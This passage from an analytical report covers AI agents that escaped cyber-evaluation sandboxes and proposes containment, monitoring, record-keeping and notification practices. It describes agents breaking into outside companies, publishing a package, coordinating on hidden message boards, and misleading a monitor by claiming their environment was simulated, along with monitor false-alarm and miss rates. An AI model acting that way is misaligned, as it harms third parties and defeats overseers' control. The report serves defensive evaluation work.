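|---|---|---|---|
| Justify internet access | The environment stays offline unless the task needs a connection | AISI's incident, if an internal copy of the tools had been enough | OpenAI's and Irregular's incidents, where nobody meant to give agents the open internet |
| Block outbound connections at two independent layers | The sandbox and the network around it each refuse traffic that no rule allows | The break-ins from Irregular's environments | OpenAI's July intrusion, which went through a permitted service |
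| Remove or isolate shared services | Agents get no service that also connects to the internet or to other runs | OpenAI's July intrusion | AISI's incident, where agents found each other's material on GitHub |
| Use separate credentials | Each run gets its own login, with few rights | OpenAI's first message board, which relied on a shared login | The later board, which agents built without that login |
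| Check invented names | The tester looks up every fictional name before every run | The attacks on the company with the matching name | Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, under a name nobody owned |
| State the scope truthfully | The prompt lists permitted systems, forbids the rest and describes the connection correctly | Opus 4.7's attack on the company with the matching name | OpenAI's July intrusion, where many agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds |
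| Confirm that the task can be solved | Someone completes it by the intended route, with the same prompt and machines | OpenAI's July intrusion, and perhaps AISI's two worst runs | The January break-in, where the agent cut off its own target partway through |
| Probe the finished environment | The tester tries to reach the outside from every machine in the exercise | The break-ins from Irregular's environments, and Kimi K3's download | AISI's incident, where the tester already knew that the connection was open |

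No single measure covers every case, mainly because the boundary failed in a different way each time.

### Deciding on a connection

AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access, which had been standard in its cyber testing. Under the new rule, needing to download tools should rarely be reason enough, since testers can usually install them in advance.

A justification is a weak check if only the people who want the result read it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of them on isolation and the handling of credentials. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which they must meet beforehand. Both changes involve a second organisation in the decision. It would make sense to decide on internet access and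 classifiers together, because a tester who switches off the classifiers is relying on containment.

If a task needs something from outside, testers usually put it on an allow-list. They tend to judge each entry by what data could leave through it. GitLab argues in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) that this overlooks a second risk, because an agent that takes over a listed service can also reach whatever that service can. OpenAI's package service was such a case. Testers therefore have to restrict the service's connections as well as the agent's.

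The safest arrangement is probably for the tester to fill a store of packages before the test and then disconnect it from the internet. An agent that takes over the store can't reach outside systems through it. But the agent also can't fetch a tool that nobody foresaw, so the test may understate its ability. Testers can also reduce risk by allowing access only to the specific resources a test needs. In the Kimi K3 test, a copy of a few repositories could probably have replaced access to all of GitHub.

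### Two layers and the services between them

A second layer of network blocking helps only if a single mistake can't disable both layers. OpenAI now has one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the cluster of machines around it. It is also adding controls that stop a workload from changing its own network boundary, and it requires untrusted code to run inside a virtual machine.

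The layers should be of different kinds, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On 9 July two of its agents, working separately, took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out by exploiting the package service, which it was allowed to contact. A second firewall with the same exception would also have let it through. OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly through other systems, except for a cached web service that some tasks need.

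An outer block would have been more useful at Irregular, where the connection was open. It would have had to surround the whole exercise, because in one test the agent got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. Ideally, someone other than the person who configured the test would run the block, so that a misunderstanding about the intended settings could not affect both layers.

Separate credentials limit what agents can do to one another's runs. If each of OpenAI's agents had used its own login, without permission to write to the package service, the first message board could not have formed. But separate logins would probably not have prevented the takeover of the service on 26 June, because agents used a flaw to turn an ordinary login into an administrator's, and a separate login would have worked just as well. Testers also can't control credentials they didn't issue. In AISI's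 test, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

### Names that nobody else can own

Irregular plans to check its invented names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time. That check would probably have protected the company whose name it had used. A search for exact matches would still miss some cases, such as a run Irregular mentions in which a model strayed to a site with a somewhat similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

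A name check would not have protected the developers in AISI's test. The agent found them through what iTnews describes as coincidental matches, and a tester could have found their project only by searching for the same words. Testers can do this for a few obvious phrases, but not for everything an agent might try in 34 hours.

In the PyPI case, a search for an existing owner would have found nothing wrong. Mythos 5 could publish under the package name because nobody had registered it. Testers can prevent this by registering their invented domains and package names themselves, which also stops strangers from taking them later. For domains, they can instead use the endings that internet standards reserve for testing, which nobody can buy, although these look artificial.

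### What instructions can and cannot do

In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Its later replays support this more strongly for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5, on which reminders soon lost their effect.

Instructions in the prompt also have to be true, and those at Irregular were not. Testers could avoid this mistake by checking the connections before writing the part of the prompt about internet access. A columnist in SC Media writes that an evaluation's scope can be correct while its environment is wrong, and proposes keeping a configuration record for every evaluation, as software companies do for their releases. Testers who later discovered a fault could use the record to identify which runs it affected.

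The most striking evidence in favour of instructions comes from experiments in which OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software of Codex, its public coding product. Out-of-scope attacks during ExploitGym could then drop to less than 1% of their level under OpenAI's simpler test prompts.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and a containment plan can't rely on them. The figure is relative to a baseline rate that OpenAI does not give. If 20% of agents had attacked out-of-scope systems under the simpler prompts, one per cent of that would be 1 agent in 500, and a test with 10,000 agents would still produce about 20 attackers. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used.

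The figure also comes from a single benchmark, where the incident had already happened, and may not hold for other tasks or models. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes violated even an explicit ban. OpenAI's comparison changed both the instructions and the software, so it doesn't show which made the difference. Testers should still use such instructions, because they take almost no effort to add, but should build the sandbox as if the agent will not follow them.

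### Tasks with no known solution

AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. The best check is to complete the task under the same conditions the agent will face. Running a known solution with the actual prompt would have exposed AISI's prompt mix-up. The time limit should match too. One target at Irregular shut down automatically after 24 hours, and a person with a ready solution would have finished too early to notice.

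Testers can't do this for the hardest tests. AISI deliberately planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy, the hardened range that two OpenAI models solved in December, so it had no intended solution to try. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks pose a similar problem, because some are probably impossible but others may just be too hard for today's models. A tester who removed them all would lose the tasks that could distinguish the next model from today's.

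Testers who keep such tasks should give the agent a working way to stop without penalty. They should also run these tasks under their strictest isolation, even when the rest of the benchmark runs under something looser, because a stuck agent is more likely to look for a way out of the test environment.

### Probing the finished environment

Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the steps that could have revealed the problem at Irregular sooner. The simplest check is to open a command line inside the environment and try to contact an outside address. But a test from the agent's own container would have found only one of the three routes at Irregular. The tester has to try every machine, using every credential the agent could find there.

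Such a test finds connections that somebody left open, but finding unknown flaws like those in OpenAI's package service requires attacking the environment. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to carry out these attacks, and it plans to repeat them regularly because routine changes can open new gaps. AISI published a similar exercise on 7 July 2026, in which it used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. The exercise could not have prevented AISI's own incident less than three weeks later, because the open connection was intentional.

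### The dispute over realism

Irregular considers controlled internet access critical for some tests because scenarios are less realistic without it. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said in a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal that models are being tested on the internet whether or not anyone intends it. That may be true, but it is hardly a reason to keep testing them there.

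The writer Ava Callegari takes a stricter view, summarised in Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del experimento*. Callegari accepts that a sealed test can hide what a model can do, but denies that realism entitles testers to experiment on other people's infrastructure or contact people who don't know about the test. Callegari proposes that evaluations begin with simulated networks, copied services and invented targets, then move to closely monitored environments with decoy data and a few authorised destinations. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with human approval, and only if those systems were on an explicit list.

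Irregular asks only for controlled access and Callegari does not rule it out, so they differ mainly over how often a test needs it. AISI's practice has moved towards keeping tests offline. In August it defended open internet access in tests, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It still recorded a very large increase in ability. The agents built or repaired their own tools during the test, which weakens the argument that they need to download them.

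An offline range leaves some things out, such as passwords exposed in public and real people to deceive. Testers can easily plant passwords. People are harder to imitate, but testers can recruit consenting volunteers to find out whether a model can deceive people. Four compromises between a sealed test and an open connection have different weaknesses.

**Recorded copies of websites.** The agent can search and read pages that the tester saved beforehand, and none of its requests leave the laboratory. This is enough for manuals and software downloads. However, the agent can't read a page that nobody saved, and it may infer from such gaps that it is in a test. A cache that fetches live pages on request can look the same to the agent, but it sends requests outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents used such a cache to set up their May relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI still permits live fetching for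 some lower-risk work, case by case and under its new controls.

Testers can build **simulated services**, such as private imitations of PyPI, GitHub or an email provider, where the agent can publish or deceive without reaching anyone real. Mythos 5's package would have been harmless in a simulated registry, and the testers would have learned just as much about the model. But good imitations are expensive, and poor ones distort the result if the model recognizes them as fake, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's simulations. Over time, frequent testing in convincing copies of the internet may also give models more reason to assume that the real internet is a copy, which is the mistake Mythos 5 made.

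**Read-only access.** A gateway lets the agent fetch live pages but blocks logins and uploads. This would have prevented the posts on GitHub and the upload to PyPI, but not harm done by reading, such as copying a company's user data from an unprotected page. Read requests can also trigger actions. For example, OpenAI's agents got a public screenshot service to carry out instructions for them by giving it a specially written web address. Read-only access therefore also needs a short allow-list.

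**Human approval of each outside action.** A person reviewing each action can spot a fake identity that a filter would miss, but the number of actions makes this difficult. AISI's runs averaged about 1,700 messages each, and a testing company may complete thousands of runs for one model. Reviewers working at that pace would soon approve almost everything. Approval is more practical for rare steps, such as opening an account, sending a message or contacting a site for the first time. Even then, the agent may disguise its purpose, as Mythos 5 did with its supposed bug fix.

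Recorded copies and simulated services seem better for most hacking tests, because a mistake in either affects only the tester. Read-only access and human approval still expose outsiders if the gateway or the reviewer fails, so testers should need a specific reason to use them.

### Why isolation depends on the model

The Zero Energy test imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The agents started without a login and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the network's research section. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

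A setup error made the exercise easier than AISI intended. Zorz explains that a fault in the range's router let the models make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well with the simulated machines. AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

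For containment, the difference between models matters more than the success itself. The same network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but stopped neither of its successors. A tester who tried a sandbox with GPT-5.6 Sol in July might still have considered it safe in the autumn, when it no longer was. Other tests show the same jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates on its FrontierCyber benchmark rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra on hard tasks, and from 14% to 63% on easy ones.

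Sandboxes have become outdated just as quickly. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), published in March, describes an AISI and University of Oxford benchmark in which agents escaped from containers only through known weaknesses. By July, OpenAI's agents were finding new flaws in the software around them.

The router fault shows that even careful builders make mistakes. Security specialists had helped AISI build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design, but the models still started with more access than anyone intended. However, the exercise had no internet connection. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the test. The fault only made a test result harder to interpret, whereas a configuration error at Irregular led to break-ins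 at real companies.

A tester has to build a sandbox strong enough to contain a new model before the test shows how capable that model is. Part of the answer is to attack the empty environment first with the strongest model already available. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since the median for a successful Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra is $168. The tester then needs a margin for the new model's extra ability. The best margin is to have no connection to outside systems, because an agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist, however skilled it is at hacking. A closed model still needs a link to its developer's servers, but the tester can restrict that link to the model's text.

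### Standards for test environments

In August Irregular promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers within weeks to strengthen shared practices, but no joint standard seems to have resulted so far.

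Governments have produced guidance rather than rules. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security of its own evaluations, including the work still to be done. On 12 October, it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for AI developers. Neither publication binds other organisations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July. AISI announced this on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and before the incidents at Irregular and AISI became public, so the document is very unlikely to have taken account of these incidents.

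There is not yet an established industry standard for scoring sandboxes. The chief executive of the software company Coder looked for one and, in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, reported finding almost nothing. The risk framework of the American standards agency NIST covers how organisations manage risk, and the five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for AI developers concern the theft of a model's weights. The closest match was a draft taxonomy from March 2026, still under community review, which divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer with no enforcement gets 0, and one that the agent could ignore gets 1. On that scale, telling the agent in a prompt that it has no internet access doesn't raise the network layer's score if the connection is open.

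Such a score would help a developer compare testing companies, and might have exposed Irregular's open connections before a model exposed them. However, it describes only the sandbox, and Zero Energy showed how quickly a barrier can become inadequate when the model changes. A useful standard would have to tie each rating to the models the tester had tried against the sandbox, and cancel the rating when a stronger model arrived.

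## Detecting and stopping an evaluation that has reached outsiders

A sandbox can fail without anyone knowing, so testers also need to notice when an agent has reached outsiders and stop it. This is difficult in a hacking test because ordinary security alarms detect hacking, which the tester has told the agent to do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the September study of the break-ins from Irregular's environments, shows how little such alarms help. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from three released models on the transcripts of three of the incidents. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while still processing the instructions. When only the agents' actions were scored, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent had reached the internet.

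When a customer uses a released model, a single classifier flag is enough to end the session. The same rule would end nearly every run of a hacking test, so Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers there. Testers instead need an alarm that detects only attacks on systems outside the exercise. Such an attack can differ from a permitted one only in its target address.

### Rare runs among many

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would have raised about 141 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would have been real. A reviewer who has dismissed twenty alarms in a row will probably expect the next one to be false too.

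Even that error rate is hard to achieve, because a monitor usually checks each action and a run contains many. The runs in AISI's July test averaged about 1,700 messages. If a monitor checked 1,700 actions per run and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them at random, it would raise a false alarm in about 82% of harmless runs. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of runs, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1.7 million actions. In practice, the requirement is somewhat looser because mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs. But a monitor that seems accurate on single actions can still raise too many false alarms over long runs to be useful.

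Reading a random sample works even less well. A sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a tester would have had to read about 15,400 to have a 50% chance. Sampling is good for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it gives very little evidence about whether a rare one has occurred at all.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. Ending 141 runs out of 141,006 would cost a tester little, about $24,000 if each run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest range. Waking an engineer 141 times would be more disruptive, and pausing a whole evaluation 141 times would make testing impractical. It therefore makes sense to end a single run automatically and leave larger decisions to people. The monitor would tend to interrupt the most resourceful agents, which could make a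 model look less capable than it is, but testers can report the interrupted runs separately.

AISI's test had a far higher rate, with out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, but the two rates are not comparable. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cyber testing at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained access, across many tests and several models, whereas 43 of AISI's 122 runs used Mythos 5, the model most likely to go out of scope. AISI also counted any action outside the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. Finally, AISI's staff reviewed all of their runs, whereas Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed a case.

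The difference in rates affects which detection method makes sense. A random sample of 20 AISI transcripts would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one affected run. In a small test with an open connection, a person reading transcripts each evening could well notice the problem. In Anthropic's much larger set, only automated monitoring had a realistic chance of noticing it.

### Watching the network

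In a sealed test, network traffic gives the clearest signal, because any connection to a public address is a fault, whether the agent's hacking is good or bad. At Irregular, an alarm on such connections would have gone off the first time an agent reached the internet, before any break-in. Anthropic acknowledged in July that watching the evaluation logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

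This rule stops working once agents can use a service that has its own outside connection. OpenAI's agents sent requests to the package service, which then contacted the internet, so an alarm at the sandbox would have recorded only permitted traffic. Testers also have to monitor what leaves the service. OpenAI is now checking approved connections for intrusions, unusual volumes of traffic and data being taken out. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys such as a false password. No legitimate task requires them, so any use is suspicious.

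The alerts that OpenAI received during the summer were all about its own systems: scanning inside its research network in June, an outage of its package service in July, and unusual activity around its cloud accounts on 19 July. None was about Hugging Face or the Modal customer, although agents had been breaking into outside systems since 9 July. Companies naturally monitor what they own, so an evaluator can have good internal security and still not know about the harm its agents do elsewhere.

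### Reading the transcript as it grows

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read an agent's commands and written reasoning during the run or afterwards. Anthropic tested how well several of its existing monitors would have worked on the three incidents it had studied most closely. One was the filter in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges each action before Anthropic's coding agent takes it. Another was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage.

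| Monitor | Mythos 5 (PyPI package) | Opus 4.7 (matching name) | Internal research model (lost target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% | More than 40% |
| Auto-mode filter | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, after the model had described the harm |
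| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | No figure published | Not flagged |

The auto-mode filter may have scored low on the research model because it was instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. An exemption for permitted hacking can easily cover attacks on outsiders too.

The results for the offline monitor are more worrying. Mythos 5's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor raised the share of flagged actions from about 1% to about 50%, but it also made the monitor miss the research model's attack, because the actions alone didn't show that anyone had been harmed. The best response is probably to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and treat an alarm from either as real, though this would produce more false alarms.

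Anthropic has since built a live monitor specifically for tests, which it described in August. The monitor looks for aggressive probing of the environment, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour in the past incidents, which is encouraging, but it built them after those incidents and has published no false-alarm rate. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has also introduced live monitoring for web-search tests that still need a connection and temporarily stopped many other tests with internet access.

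A model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour, so Anthropic modified the version used in training so as not to encourage this.

Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. A monitor with a list of permitted machines can check each target against it instead of guessing from context. Irregular's prompts contained no such list, so even a good monitor would have had nothing to check targets against.

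### Stopping the test

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

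The important change is the new default, under which the on-call staff who let the test continue in June would have to show that the alert was false. But "false" is ambiguous in a hacking test, because an engineer could correctly conclude that the scanning came from an authorised exercise and close the alert on that basis. OpenAI's planned framework should help because it lists attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs as reasons to escalate, and the June responders had found signs of both.

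The rule is also too slow for some kinds of harm. Its two steps can take up to an hour from detection to a pause. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for slightly less than an hour. At Hugging Face, internal data was first disclosed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A person can decide within an hour whether to stop a whole evaluation, but blocking a particular upload or login must be automatic.

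Staff on call should be able to stop a test without asking the team that wants its result, and restarting should require approval from someone else. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return. The approval to restart may matter as much as the power to stop, because after OpenAI's restart in July, agents were back on the internet within hours.

Ending runs one at a time is impractical when a test has tens of thousands of agents, so OpenAI is developing tools that can halt a particular test, or every workload or agent of a given type, across the company. Events in July showed why it needs these tools and why it must know where each model is running. OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym on 20 July, but did not report until 23 July that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down. On 29 July it also shut down a little-used version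 that it had found in the meantime.

Stopping the agents doesn't remove what they have created or installed. On OpenAI's side, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. At Hugging Face, the agents had planted a script on the company's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Such a script can keep running after the last agent has stopped, and the tester can't remove it without the affected party's help. Testers should therefore cut the outside connections first, save the evidence, and treat the test as still open until someone has dealt with what the agents left on outside systems.

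### OpenAI's claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, more than three days before the first disclosure from Hugging Face's servers. Many of them also wrote openly about what they were doing, which is the easiest case for a monitor that reads reasoning.

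However, this judgement was made in hindsight. OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it expanded the monitoring, and it acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this type of behaviour in old records. It has not published how many false alarms the system would have raised among tens of thousands of agents over the same days. A monitor that would have flagged the right activity on 8 July is much less useful if it would also have flagged hundreds of harmless runs.

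An alert "more than a day" before the breach, as OpenAI described it, may also have come too late for other people. The agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before the disclosure at Hugging Face, and began using the account at Organization 1 that evening. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have fit OpenAI's description but come after both events.

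OpenAI is probably right about the timing of the warning, and a day is ample time to stop a test under the 30-minute rule. But the alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Replaying old transcripts can't show whether they would have, because that depends on how they would have interpreted the alert.

### METR's judgement on Anthropic's monitoring

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's monitoring while assessing the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that this risk was low and included an appendix on how the company monitors the use of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities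 were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's own experiment supports METR's doubts, because the offline monitor that would have missed the PyPI upload is the one described in the risk report, though a break-in at a small company is much less harmful than the catastrophes the review covers.

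Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. But it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Outsiders can't check the withheld examples. METR's separate investigation of the incidents at Irregular should provide firmer evidence, because METR has access to transcripts and employees.

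A review can easily miss such cases. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The known Anthropic break-ins fell outside that period, in January and from April onwards, and happened in environments built by an external company.

### Searching through past runs

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began searching past runs, and found the first three incidents within another day. To work that quickly, it had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed the set containing the January break-in. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR.

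Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

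Anthropic knew of all four incidents before it began searching 481 million transcripts. Three had taken a day to find, and the fourth turned up when people assembled the records more carefully. The larger search added some assurance that there was no fifth case of that severity, and it extended the check to training and to tests that nobody had thought of as risky. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the search as necessary to find the incidents, and argues that almost no other developer could afford one. But the incidents were found without it, and a smaller developer could therefore achieve a good deal by starting with its hacking tests and making sure its list of them is complete.

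The assurance has limits. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 0.1% of all transcripts would produce 481,000 false alarms, so the second stage had to be strict, and a strict filter can discard real cases. The search did find the PyPI incident again, even though Mythos 5's reasoning had misled the offline monitor, but Anthropic already knew about that case. The assurance's wording also doesn't rule out less severe incidents. A separate scan, which Anthropic reported in August, found several faulty sandbox settings that models had used in internal tests, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

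OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. According to its reconstruction, agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, more than two months before the June alert. Nobody was looking for such files at the time, but the logs still existed.

### The records each run should leave

A tester needs the transcript and a second record that the agent could not have written to, because the transcript may omit what the network did and the agent may have tampered with it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* discusses the false outputs in OpenAI's transcripts under the heading "The transcript is not evidence", which is too strong a claim for falsifications that small. The machine controlling the network boundary can keep the second record by logging every outside address contacted, when, and how much data went each way.

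The tester should also record the exact model version, the prompt, the network settings, the safeguards that were switched off, and the credentials issued to the run, so that a later investigator knows what the environment was like at the time. It should record the public addresses its traffic came from as well, because those are often all that an affected party has in its logs.

The Hugging Face case shows how such records can be combined. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that during its own investigation it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Neither company could have made the connection so firmly from its own records. The link would have been harder to prove if OpenAI had deleted the agents'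 files during the clean-up.

Testers should also keep logging what safety filters detect, even when they turn off the filters' blocking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure to do this outside evaluations. Until April 2026, a setting on Anthropic's human feedback platforms disabled both the filters' blocking and their logging, so nobody could later find the dangerous exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. In a hacking test, the filters would flag too many actions for the flags to work as an alarm. But testers could compare the flags with the network log to quickly find which flagged actions were aimed at outside addresses.

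The January break-in was discovered seven months later, so a 90-day retention period would have been far too short. A year seems a reasonable minimum for tests run with safeguards off. Long retention puts affected parties at risk, because the transcripts may contain their passwords and personal data. Testers should encrypt those records and limit who can open them, rather than destroy the only evidence of what was taken.

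### Why contracts have to secure the records

When an outside company builds the test, the developer may have the transcripts, while the testing company has the network settings and the logs of the machines in the exercise. Anthropic said after the Irregular incidents that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A developer that discovers a fault months later may find that the testing company has deleted its records or has no obligation to search them.

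The SC Media column on testing contracts calls in its title for a "retrospective right". Such a right would let a developer have completed runs re-examined when a fault is discovered, even after the contract has ended. The contract would have to name the records each side keeps and for how long, and forbid deletion once either side suspects an incident. It should also allow the parties to use the records to answer an outsider who reports an attack, since the outsider has no contract to rely on. The right is particularly useful when the companies are in different countries, because the developer doesn't have to begin by asking a foreign court for the logs.

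Confidentiality makes this harder for a company like Irregular, whose records may reveal the results of competing developers. The contract could require the supplier to search its records on all customers and tell each customer what concerns it, or to let an independent reviewer do so. Irregular passed Anthropic's warning on to OpenAI, but customers who share a supplier shouldn't have to depend on its goodwill for such warnings.

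Both companies also need the power to stop a test. Under Anthropic's practices for outside testers, the test environment may have only one outside connection, to the model itself, and the access keys stay outside the environment. Either company can then end every run by closing that connection, unless the model runs on the tester's own machines.

Anthropic's published practices for outside testers cover isolation, checks before the test, scope and live monitoring, but they set no retention period and do not mention the right to search old runs. A testing company could follow all of them and still delete its logs a week after delivering the results, and then nobody could trace an incident like the one in January.

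## Telling affected parties and governments

After an agent breaks into an outsider's systems, the tester usually has the best record of what it did. The victim needs that record to fix the vulnerability and replace whatever the agent took. Hugging Face waited nine days for it, and at least one of the companies that Claude broke into waited at least about three months. The main AI laws on incident reporting would not have shortened these waits, because they require developers to inform governments rather than victims.

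### From intrusion to notice

| Case | Agents first reached outsiders | Tester made the discovery | Victim heard from the tester | Authorities heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | 9 July (Modal customer), 11 July (Hugging Face) | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) | Police by 16 July, from Hugging Face; European Commission before OpenAI's announcement | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (its source) |
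| Anthropic's models at Irregular | April, in the earliest of the first three cases | 24 July | 27 July | European Commission before 30 July | 30 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Date unclear, partly through GitHub | National Cyber Security Centre, 28 July | August |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | May or June | Some weeks before 4 September | Unclear | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September, from outside researchers |

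OpenAI and Meta disclosed their own break-ins from Irregular's environments on 4 and 5 August, but it is unclear when the victims heard.

The Commission heard about the first two cases quickly. Officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before going public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI connected its test to Hugging Face only on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it must have briefed the Commission within about a day.

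Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. It could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a model with public weights. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some exposed credentials and learned that the company had already replaced some of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this a favourite detail of the story. It also supports giving early notice, because OpenAI sent that routine request before it understood what its agents had done.

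Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the victims and Irregular the following Monday. It had trouble reaching one of the three companies. That delay was short compared with the months that had already passed, but Irregular could have kept testing other developers' models in the same environments over the weekend.

The German wiki took longer to become public. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that the agents had permission only to read the 25-year-old programming site, but found a web request that let them write to it and left more than 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later, saying in a statement quoted by Satter that the industry did "not yet have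 a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI then counted 18 more undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July, according to another Reuters report on Euronext. It is unclear how much of this happened in evaluations rather than training, but the sites' owners needed to know either way.

### What the delays cost

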